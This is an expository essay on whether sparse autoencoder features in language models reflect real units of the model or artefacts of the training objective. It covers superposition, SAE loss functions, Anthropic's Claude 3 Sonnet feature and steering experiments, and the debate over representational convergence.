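# Sparse autoencoder features: the real structure of language, or what is useful for reconstruction?

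## What a sparse autoencoder does and what "natural joints" could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Many of the components correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a famous bridge or a kind of error in computer code. Researchers call these components features and use them in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of neural networks produce their outputs.

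Researchers disagree about what the features are. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked, when the method was new, whether a model really consists of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took neither side, though they thought that the appearance of similar features in different models favoured the first answer. The doubt arises because an SAE learns to rebuild the model's activity from few parts, and no one gives it a list of the parts of a language or a language model. Its features may mark divisions that were already there, or they may be whatever parts make it easier to rebuild the activity from only a few of them.

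### Tokens and activations

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and sends the vector through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. In a simple example from Işık's (2026) lecture slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, a layer detects "Michael" and "Jordan" in the vector and adds a component for "plays basketball". Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, an activation in the residual stream has 768 numbers.

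Interpreting neurons one at a time gives poor results. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, called "polysemantic", are common. If the model distinguishes citations from Korean text at all, it must do so through combinations of neurons.

### Directions and superposition

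The usual proposal about those combinations is the linear representation hypothesis. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the sum as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of a feature and x₁ its value. The classic example uses vectors for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

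The hypothesis has several versions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, that models represent some concepts linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts linearly. They regard the weak version as well supported because simple classifiers trained on activations (probes) detect many properties, and adding a direction to an activation (steering) often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version is false for some models. Chris Olah wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of research notes from the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, that earlier definitions had conflated the claim that features add and scale linearly with the claim that each feature occupies a single dimension. A feature could be two-dimensional and still add and scale linearly. An ordinary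 SAE, whose parts are single directions, is best suited to features that each occupy one dimension.

A space with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model evidently distinguishes far more than 768 things. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

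Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose five features are assigned evenly spaced directions in a plane, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0, the resulting arrow has a value of 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature. But if two features with one other direction between them both have the value 1, the value along each of their directions is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the value along the inactive direction between them is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same procedure then removes both active features and leaves the inactive one. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive most of the time, so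 two are rarely active at once.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem. They generated artificial inputs with a known number of features and trained each network to compress them into fewer numbers and then recover the originals. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features became sparse, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. Because the researchers had made the features themselves, they could call superposition the "ground truth" about these networks rather than just an interpretation. They also said it is very unclear how far the result extends to real networks.

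### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

If activations are sparse sums over a large number of overlapping directions, then one can try to find the directions by searching for a set that rebuilds many activations with few active at a time. Mathematicians call the general problem sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form, here in slightly simpler symbols:

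f = σ(Ex + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = Df + c  (decoder)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies a function σ that sets negative numbers, and in some versions small ones, to zero. The result f is a much longer list than x, with one value for each SAE feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix D, then adds the results and a bias c to give the reconstruction x̂. The columns of D form the dictionary. An SAE feature therefore has two parts, a rule in the encoder for when it is active and a direction in the decoder that it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts these parameters over millions or billions of activations to reduce the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty S(f) for lack of sparsity in f. The coefficient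 λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

Take an invented layer whose activations have two numbers, and an SAE with three features. Their directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), all of length 1. Let the encoder use the same three directions with a bias of −0.2 for each, and let the decoder have no bias. The activation x = (−1, 2) then encodes as follows:

- feature 1: −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, which becomes 0
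- feature 2: 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 2
- feature 3: 0.6 − 1.6 − 0.2 = −1.2, which becomes 0

One feature is active, with the value 2. The decoder returns 2d₂ = (−1.2, 1.6), which misses x by (0.2, 0.4), a squared error of 0.20. If the penalty is the sum of the feature values and λ is 0.1, the penalty term adds 0.20, so the loss is 0.40.

The same dictionary can also reconstruct x exactly, as 0.5d₁ + 2.5d₂. That code's only loss is the penalty, 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, so training at this setting favours an encoder that switches on both features. At λ = 0.5 the order reverses, because the single-feature code has a loss of 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.20 and the exact one has a loss of 1.50. Whether feature 1 counts as present therefore depends on a coefficient the researcher picked, even when the activation and the directions stay the same.

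SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Leask and colleagues describe four kinds:

- L1 SAEs use the penalty from the example, the sum of the feature values, which also shrinks the values that ought to stay large.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values for each token and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same budget to a whole batch of tokens during training, so that one token may use more features than another, and switch to a fixed threshold afterwards.
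- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, set any value below it to zero, and penalise the number of active features instead of their size.

Doubling a column of D and halving the feature's value lowers a penalty on the size of feature values without changing the reconstruction, so researchers either fix the length of the columns or count it in the penalty. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma models and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama, with hundreds of features active out of tens of thousands or more. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained much larger SAEs, with up to 34 million features, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (this average is the SAE's L0), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations (the explained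 variance).

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect how well the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The loss has no term for meaning, grammar or what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues saw leaving out later layers as an advantage, because a feature's effects on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes more cautiously that the objective favours reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular structure is a separate matter. Sharkey and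 colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could be perfectly sparse and still explain nothing, if it assigned a separate feature to every activation in the training data.

There is still a mathematical reason to think that pressure for short descriptions can lead to real units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, the feature values can be recovered from the activation, and the inputs are varied enough to exercise every combination of K features. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. It gives the example of a person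 who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the single word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person sees a tree alone. Describing that tree takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", whereas someone with separate words for the two things would need only "tree". The proof therefore depends on inputs in which features appear separately, and Peng and colleagues grant that it does not establish that language models have such units.

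### Three places where joints could lie

The image of natural joints comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates praises dividing things into classes "where the natural joints are", rather than breaking the parts like a bad carver. His model is the living body, which naturally divides into a right and a left side. He divides madness in the same way, into a left-handed love that deserves blame and a divine love that deserves praise. Later philosophers used the image for the idea that the world comes in objective kinds. *Plato's joints* (2008), an essay on the metaphor, gives electrons, biological species and fear as typical examples. Sharkey and colleagues brought the image to interpretability when they asked how best to carve a neural network "at its joints".

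The metaphor of natural joints is weaker than it looks. *Plato's joints* examines real skeletons as a butcher and a biologist see them, and concludes that even an animal's bones have no single natural division. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that talk of joints assumes, without argument, that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of what one wants to explain.

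Before we can ask whether SAE features follow natural joints, we need to say what those joints divide. A feature might follow a division in the language, such as between singular and plural, past and present, or one word and another. It might follow a division in the world that the language describes, such as between one person and another or one chemical element and another, whatever words the text uses for them. Or it might follow a division in the model's own computation by picking out a quantity that some layers produce and later layers use, and only then is it a true feature of the model.

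Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle* of a representation and its *content*. The vehicle is the internal state that carries the information, for instance a direction among the activations, and the content is what that state is about. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. Divisions in language and in the world are divisions among contents, whereas divisions in the model's computation are among vehicles, which may not match contents that people have words for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Dividing that network correctly yields waves, which are not part of how addition is usually taught.

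Suppose an SAE contains a feature that is active on the word "Tuesday" and on nothing else. It perfectly separates one English word from all others, but it doesn't track the day itself. The feature is active in the song title "Ruby Tuesday", where the word doesn't refer to a day, and inactive on "the day after Monday" and on a calendar date that falls on a Tuesday. It may not be a unit of the model either. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that language models arrange the weekdays in a circle and use the circle to do arithmetic on days. If the unit is the whole circle, the Tuesday feature captures only one point on it. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Templeton and colleagues is active on pictures of the bridge as well as on mentions of it, so it corresponds more closely to a thing in the world than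 to any word.

Researchers who look for joints in the model's computation have often hoped to find a complete set. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is no rival set, no necessary feature is missing, and no unit divides into smaller ones. They treat such units as hypothetical. Two common observations are evidence against SAE features being canonical units. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature when the dictionary grows. In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate on cases where a more specific one has taken over its content. A set of units can also meet some of the three conditions without meeting the others. For example, a dictionary might contain a hundred true features of a model and miss a million, which would make it incomplete but still of some value.

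### How researchers test for joints

No one can observe a language model's true features directly, so most of the evidence is indirect. The exception comes from artificial data, where researchers make imitation activations by adding up directions they have chosen, then train an SAE on them and see which directions it recovers. Peng and colleagues, for instance, count a direction as recovered if some SAE feature points nearly the same way, and its activity as recovered if some feature is active on nearly the same inputs. Such an experiment shows what an SAE can find when the data really are a sparse sum, but not whether a language model's activations are one.

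Researchers have no list of correct features for a real model, so they test whether an SAE's features recur. They train a second SAE with a different random starting point, dictionary size or training text, and look for matching features. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Researchers partly decide for themselves how similar two features must be to match. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, after looking at how the features behaved in each case. A feature that recurs is not an accident of one run, but it could still reflect a bias that all the runs share, because they all minimise the same kind of loss.

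Leask and colleagues also devised a test of whether features are indivisible. They trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of the first. If a feature's direction is the sum of a few other directions that each make sense on their own, the feature is not indivisible.

Other tests concern meaning, and the easiest to run is the automated interpretability score. A language model writes a description of a feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. A high score means little without a control, since almost any pattern in text may fit some description. Researchers therefore also score dictionaries with random components and SAEs trained on a language model with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that these controls guard against different things. The random dictionary shows how much of the score arises without training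 the SAE, and the random model shows how much arises without training the language model.

A stricter procedure starts from categories that others have already defined, such as the tenses of a grammar, and checks whether single SAE features follow them. The risk is that a feature follows a closely related category instead. For example, a feature that seems to mark Hindi may only mark the script in which Hindi is usually written. To find out, one has to rewrite the same sentences in Latin letters and check whether the feature still activates. The result would help show whether the joint lies between languages or between scripts.

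All of this could succeed for a feature that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change the feature's value and observe the output. The careful method is to replace the activation x with x + D(f′ − f), where f is the list of feature values and f′ is the edited list. This preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so if f′ equals f, the result is exactly x. Replacing x with the edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from a poor reconstruction.

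### Why one success does not imply another

Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the claims behind these tests into four kinds. *Recoverability* is whether the procedure finds a specified target structure. *Semantic interpretability* is whether a description of a feature predicts its activity or effects, and does so better than rival descriptions. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses. *Behavioural utility* is success at a stated task. The four may agree in a given case, but their definitions don't require them to.

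An SAE can reconstruct representations well even if its features don't closely match known concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports an experiment on representations of whole sentences for which the concepts present were known in advance. It compared ordinary TopK SAEs with SAEs that had an extra loss term tying features to the known concepts. Both reconstructed the representations well, but the TopK features matched the concepts less closely. This is unsurprising, since their training didn't use the known concepts, but it does mean that low reconstruction error isn't enough to choose between dictionaries of features.

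Lamsiyah and colleagues use a small example, adapted from an argument by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, to show how a successful intervention can differ from a faithful explanation. An activation has three numbers, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number distinguishes the inputs, but nothing downstream depends on it. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs. Without intervention, the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

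Suppose that a researcher has found the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and believes that it carries the distinction between A and B. It works as a detector, because A reads √2 along v and B reads 0. The researcher then copies A's component along v into the activation for B, which gives (1, 1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, the same as the output for A. By the ordinary standard of such experiments, the direction has passed as both a detector and a cause. Yet the third number, which determines the output in the unedited model, is still zero. The edit took its information from a number that doesn't affect the output and changed the output through another that is normally inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not suggest that trained SAEs always fail like this, but the example shows that a predicted change in output is insufficient evidence of a joint in the model's computation. One must also check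 that the change came about through the path the unedited model uses.

The opposite error also occurs. If a model computes the same thing along two parallel paths, removing a feature from one of them may leave the output unchanged even though the model was using that feature. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the feature isn't real.

Utility is even less relevant to the question of joints, because it depends on what someone wants to do. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two uses of features that mark which language a text is in. A search engine that matches questions in one language with documents in another works better when its builders remove those features, while someone who wants a chatbot to answer in Swahili has to strengthen them. Because the same kind of information hurts the first task and is essential to the second, neither result can settle whether the model represents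 language identity as a unit.

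## The view that the features are units the model already has

Realists about SAE features believe that a language model contains a set of discrete units before anyone trains an SAE on it, and that the SAE finds some of them. If these units are sparse, meaning rarely active, a search for sparse directions has a good chance of finding them. The best-known case for this view comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, who proposed it as a conjecture and gathered evidence in two models of very different sizes.

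### The conjecture of "true features"

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. They noticed that features in smaller SAEs split into several features in larger ones. The smallest SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

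*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE would return if its dictionary size were unlimited. On this view, many true features lie in clusters with similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. A small dictionary cannot include every member of a cluster, so it learns one less specific feature that roughly covers them all. Feature splitting in larger dictionaries would then reveal finer detail, although a rival account attributes the splitting to the training objective. If the conjecture holds, researchers need not know the right number of features in advance, and a small dictionary is still a usable summary.

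The three base64 features show why this view is appealing. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit feature did little to raise the probability of another digit as the next token, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third feature followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, and it would be odd for a merely convenient description to reveal something its users did not know. Still, encoded text has different statistics from other encoded data, so the distinction exists in the training text whether or not the model has a unit for it.

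To connect features with the model, Bricken and colleagues examined how the features affect the model's output, which is not used to train the SAE. Their main example is a feature that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron did the same job, and the one whose activity most resembled the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, with the same design and training data but a different random starting point, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

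This is good evidence that the model uses the information in the feature, but weaker evidence that the feature is a unit the model already has. In a one-layer model, the information that distinguishes Arabic text at this point feeds almost directly into the next-token prediction, so many directions that pick out Arabic text would probably make Arabic characters more likely.

The researchers also asked whether the text alone could produce such features. They shuffled the numbers in each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone has, though they judged this by inspection.

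Some features looked like products of the method. One of the larger SAEs had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues granted that the sparsity penalty might be responsible, since it favours one active feature for "the" in physics text over two separate features for "the" and for physics. But they suspected that the model itself does, to some extent, have units for "the" in specific contexts. With separate features, the model could only add its predictions for words after "the" to its predictions for words in physics text. A dedicated feature could favour exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics, such as "Lagrangian".

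### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is far simpler than the systems people use, and at the time it was unclear whether the method would work on larger models. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

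The researchers gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, the largest SAE's Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on average. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is perhaps the study's best single piece of evidence for realism, because an SAE that had merely compressed its training data would not be expected to respond correctly to photographs. The model must already represent the picture and the name in partly the same way.

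Two other features could not be tracking particular words. One was active on a misspelt variable name in a short Python program, and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero. The other, a feature for addition, was active on the meaningless name "bar" when it referred to a function that adds two numbers. When the researchers redefined "bar" to multiply, the feature was inactive. It became active again when "bar" did no arithmetic itself but called another function that adds.

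To check such interpretations more systematically, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about a thousand passages for each of four features fitted the feature's description. Passages that strongly activated a feature nearly always fitted. Those that activated it weakly fitted more loosely. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. This procedure measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues did only basic checks of sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present, such as the Wikipedia sentences, because they found it hard to collect unbiased examples of text about a concept. A feature could therefore have scored well even if it failed to activate on many passages about its concept.

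They then steered the model by fixing a feature at a chosen value. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value made Sonnet start describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the code-error feature to a high value made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code. A strongly negative value made it give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. When they switched on the addition feature, Sonnet answered 3 for a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and explained that the program returns a sum. The researchers called this "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features.

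The researchers themselves reported a weakness in this evidence, which is that interesting results usually required setting a feature to values outside the range it reaches on ordinary text. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, while several related features are normally active together. If so, the unit the model uses may be the group. Extreme values also put the model into states it rarely or never enters on its own, so the experiments show what a direction can do more clearly than what it normally does.

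One experiment avoided this problem by removing features that were active at their ordinary values. The researchers gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, removing the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The five features look like intermediate steps in reasoning, and most were not obvious; the Lakers feature, for example, was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Templeton and colleagues admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method found only features closely tied to the input or output. Later work on circuit tracing follows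 such steps through many layers.

The team also considered whether the SAE's features were just the model's neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. On average, randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. The 82% figure rules out the simplest alternative but little more, since a random direction would probably not match a neuron either.

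A comparison in the same study bears more directly on whether SAE directions are special. For a few concepts, the researchers took the example texts they had used to find a feature and subtracted Sonnet's activations on texts without the concept from its activations on texts with it. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases adding them did not steer Sonnet as expected, even where the SAE feature did. This suggests that not every direction that separates two sets of examples is as good as an SAE feature. But the researchers used only a handful of examples for the subtraction and declined to draw a general conclusion.

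Realists also point to how the features are arranged. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), Li, Michaud and colleagues examined an SAE with about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the features by how often they were active in the same stretch of text, then again by direction alone. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. Li and colleagues think that SAEs "may be learning the true latents underlying the network's computation", where "latents" means features.

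But shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat. The result shows that the directions are not scattered at random, which both realists and most of their critics would expect. Li and colleagues also looked for a finer order, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. They found much clearer patterns in the model's own activations after removing irrelevant directions, one of which tracked word length.

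### Which concepts get a feature

If SAEs discover units that already exist, something must determine which ones they discover. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which concepts had their own feature. Concepts whose words appeared more often in text were more likely to have one. A concept had a 50% chance when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table applies this rule to the three SAEs and shows how many features each had for San Francisco.

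| Size of the SAE | Live features | Frequency for an even chance | San Francisco features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens | 1 |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million | 11 |

By the same rule, an SAE would need roughly a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with current methods would probably take much more computing power than was used to train Sonnet.

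A realist can accept all of this. The larger SAEs divided old features but also found new ones, such as features for earthquakes that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest SAE. On this view, the missing boroughs are true features that a larger dictionary would reveal.

But a model can know about a borough without having a single unit for it. Templeton and colleagues noted that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. If the model represents a rare place by such a combination, a larger SAE might still give the place its own feature, because that would make the code sparser. The new feature would then be a product of the larger dictionary. The frequency rule does not show whether a feature arises this way or matches a unit the model already has. The SAEs' training text was also very similar to Sonnet's, so the researchers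 could not tell whether a concept has to be common in what the model learned from, which would be a fact about the model, or only in what the SAE learned from, which would be a fact about the method.

### The argument from convergence

The other main argument for realism is that if separately trained models learn the same units, those units may reflect structure in the world. Bricken and colleagues found that a typical feature in one of their two models had a close counterpart in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the features are "real", or at least reproducible.

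John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect such agreement. In his example, the chaotic motion of a gas's molecules soon makes nearly all the detail in a measurement of the gas useless for predicting its behaviour. Only a few totals, such as its energy and volume, still help, so any good predictor would have to use them, whatever its design. If everyday concepts are like those totals, a model that predicts text well would come to use many of the concepts people use, and an SAE could find them in the model.

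Minyoung Huh and colleagues' related Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that as models become more capable, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from text and others from images. The proposed reason is that they approach the same statistical model of the reality behind the data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that SAE results reflect general properties of how language models organise their representations. Their evidence is that researchers have found interpretable features in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

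But these models have much else in common. People produced the text and photographs in their training data, choosing subjects that mattered to them and dividing them into their own categories. A vision model and a language model may both represent cars because people both photograph cars and write about them. Models of protein structure or of galaxies might have quite different units. The language models that He and colleagues mention also share a basic architecture, and their SAEs share a training objective.

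Some measurements support the reply. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using centered kernel alignment, a score that is high when two models represent the same inputs as similar. Trained models scored 0.612, but models with random weights scored 0.864, so a high score need not come from learning. The paper attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. Trained models may still have learned something in common, because the two scores could have different causes.

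Researchers also dispute whether models become more similar as they get larger. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that larger models can get higher similarity scores for uninteresting reasons. For example, researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger models usually have more layers to try. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. The rise with scale then largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity, but remained for measures of whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours, although the models did not agree on how far away those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove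 a real trend when applied to a maximum over layers. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

Even complete convergence between models would not show that SAE features are units the models already have. The measures of convergence compare which inputs lie near which others. Two models could match perfectly on this measure, and a researcher could still divide their shared arrangement into directions in more than one way.

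The reply from shared data is strongest against the claim that features follow divisions in the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For models that learn from human text, much of that structure is human. A realist about the model can accept this, because if the model learns the human categories that shape the text, those categories are in the model. The more serious worry is that an SAE also learns from activations on human text, so the same features could recur because the text is the same, with the model merely passing along the text's patterns. The experiment with shuffled weights counts against the simplest version of this worry, since the scrambled model yielded many single-token features but hardly any others that the researchers could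 interpret.

### What Anthropic's team claims now

The team was always more tentative than the phrase "true features" suggests. Bricken and colleagues doubted that features must be one-dimensional, and noted that if they are not, the "correct number of features" may not be well defined. Templeton and colleagues cared about interpretability, but called the combination of reconstruction and sparsity "only a proxy" for it, and did not know how to tell whether they had balanced reconstruction and sparsity well. The proxy had already failed when a different sparsity penalty improved their measurements but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they could not explain.

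Later work still describes models in terms of features. In July 2025 Chris Olah revisited an earlier mathematical account of language models in Anthropic's research notes, this time "with the Language of Features". That October Anthropic added to the evidence from photographs by reporting visual features that span different formats, including drawings made of code or typed characters. In June 2026 Anthropic still described SAEs as "a valuable tool". In May 2026 it had reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. This finding fits realism about some features better than realism about all of them, because it implies that features that look equally meaningful can differ in how much the model uses them.

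The team has also studied representations other than single directions and used methods other than SAEs. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the team's feed, lists an October 2025 paper on how a model uses curved geometric structures to count, an April 2026 paper on representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its output, and a May 2026 paper that trains Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. This work keeps the claim that models contain meaningful representations with real effects, but loosens the claim that those representations are single directions. None of the listed summaries discusses the idea of a complete set of true features. When Templeton and colleagues reissued their paper in May 2026, they acknowledged in the abstract that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture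 model computations".

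## The view that the features are shaped by the training objective

Even if a language model has true features, an SAE may not find them. Training selects the dictionary with the lowest loss, and in several cases simple enough to work out by hand, that dictionary does not match the true features. Most arguments for this view assume that true features exist, because otherwise there would be no standard by which a dictionary could be wrong.

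### Coloured shapes

Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each of these six properties has its own direction, the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and every input has exactly one colour and one shape, each with strength 1. The activation for a blue square is then b + s, where b is the direction for blue and s is the direction for square.

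A dictionary of the six true features rebuilds this exactly by giving "blue" and "square" the value 1. Two features are active, so L0 is 2. The sum of the feature values, which an L1 SAE penalises, is also 2.

Now take a dictionary of nine features, one for each combination. The sum b + s has length √2, so a "blue square" feature of length 1 has the direction (b + s)/√2 and needs the value √2:

√2 × (b + s)/√2 = b + s

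The reconstruction is again exact, but only one feature is active, and the sum of the values has fallen from 2 to about 1.41. Neither dictionary makes any error, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the nine combinations at any positive λ. The training objective therefore favours a dictionary with a feature for blue squares, even though we assumed that the network has no unit for them.

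The same calculation works for k attributes with m possible values each:

| Dictionary | Number of features | Active per input (L0) | Sum of values (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Coloured shapes | 9 | 1 | √2 |
| k attributes separately | km | k | k |
| All combinations of k attributes | m^k | 1 | √k |

If an input has four attributes with ten possible values each, an SAE can represent it with four of 40 true features or with one of 10,000 combinations. Using the combination halves the L1 penalty from 4 to 2. Many SAEs have room for 10,000 features, and a smaller one can still lower its loss by combining the values that most often occur together. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their training objective similarly favors combined features, because these use fewer of the k allowed active features and leave more to represent the rest of the activation.

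This can happen even when colours and shapes are not associated, for example when all nine combinations are equally common. The example does not contradict the proof by Peng and colleagues that true features give the shortest exact descriptions, because their proof assumes that every combination of K features occurs, and no input here is both red and blue.

The example depends on fixed strengths. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the "blue square" feature alone leaves a squared error of at least (1 − 0.5)²/2 = 0.125. Properties that vary in strength independently are therefore harder to combine into one feature.

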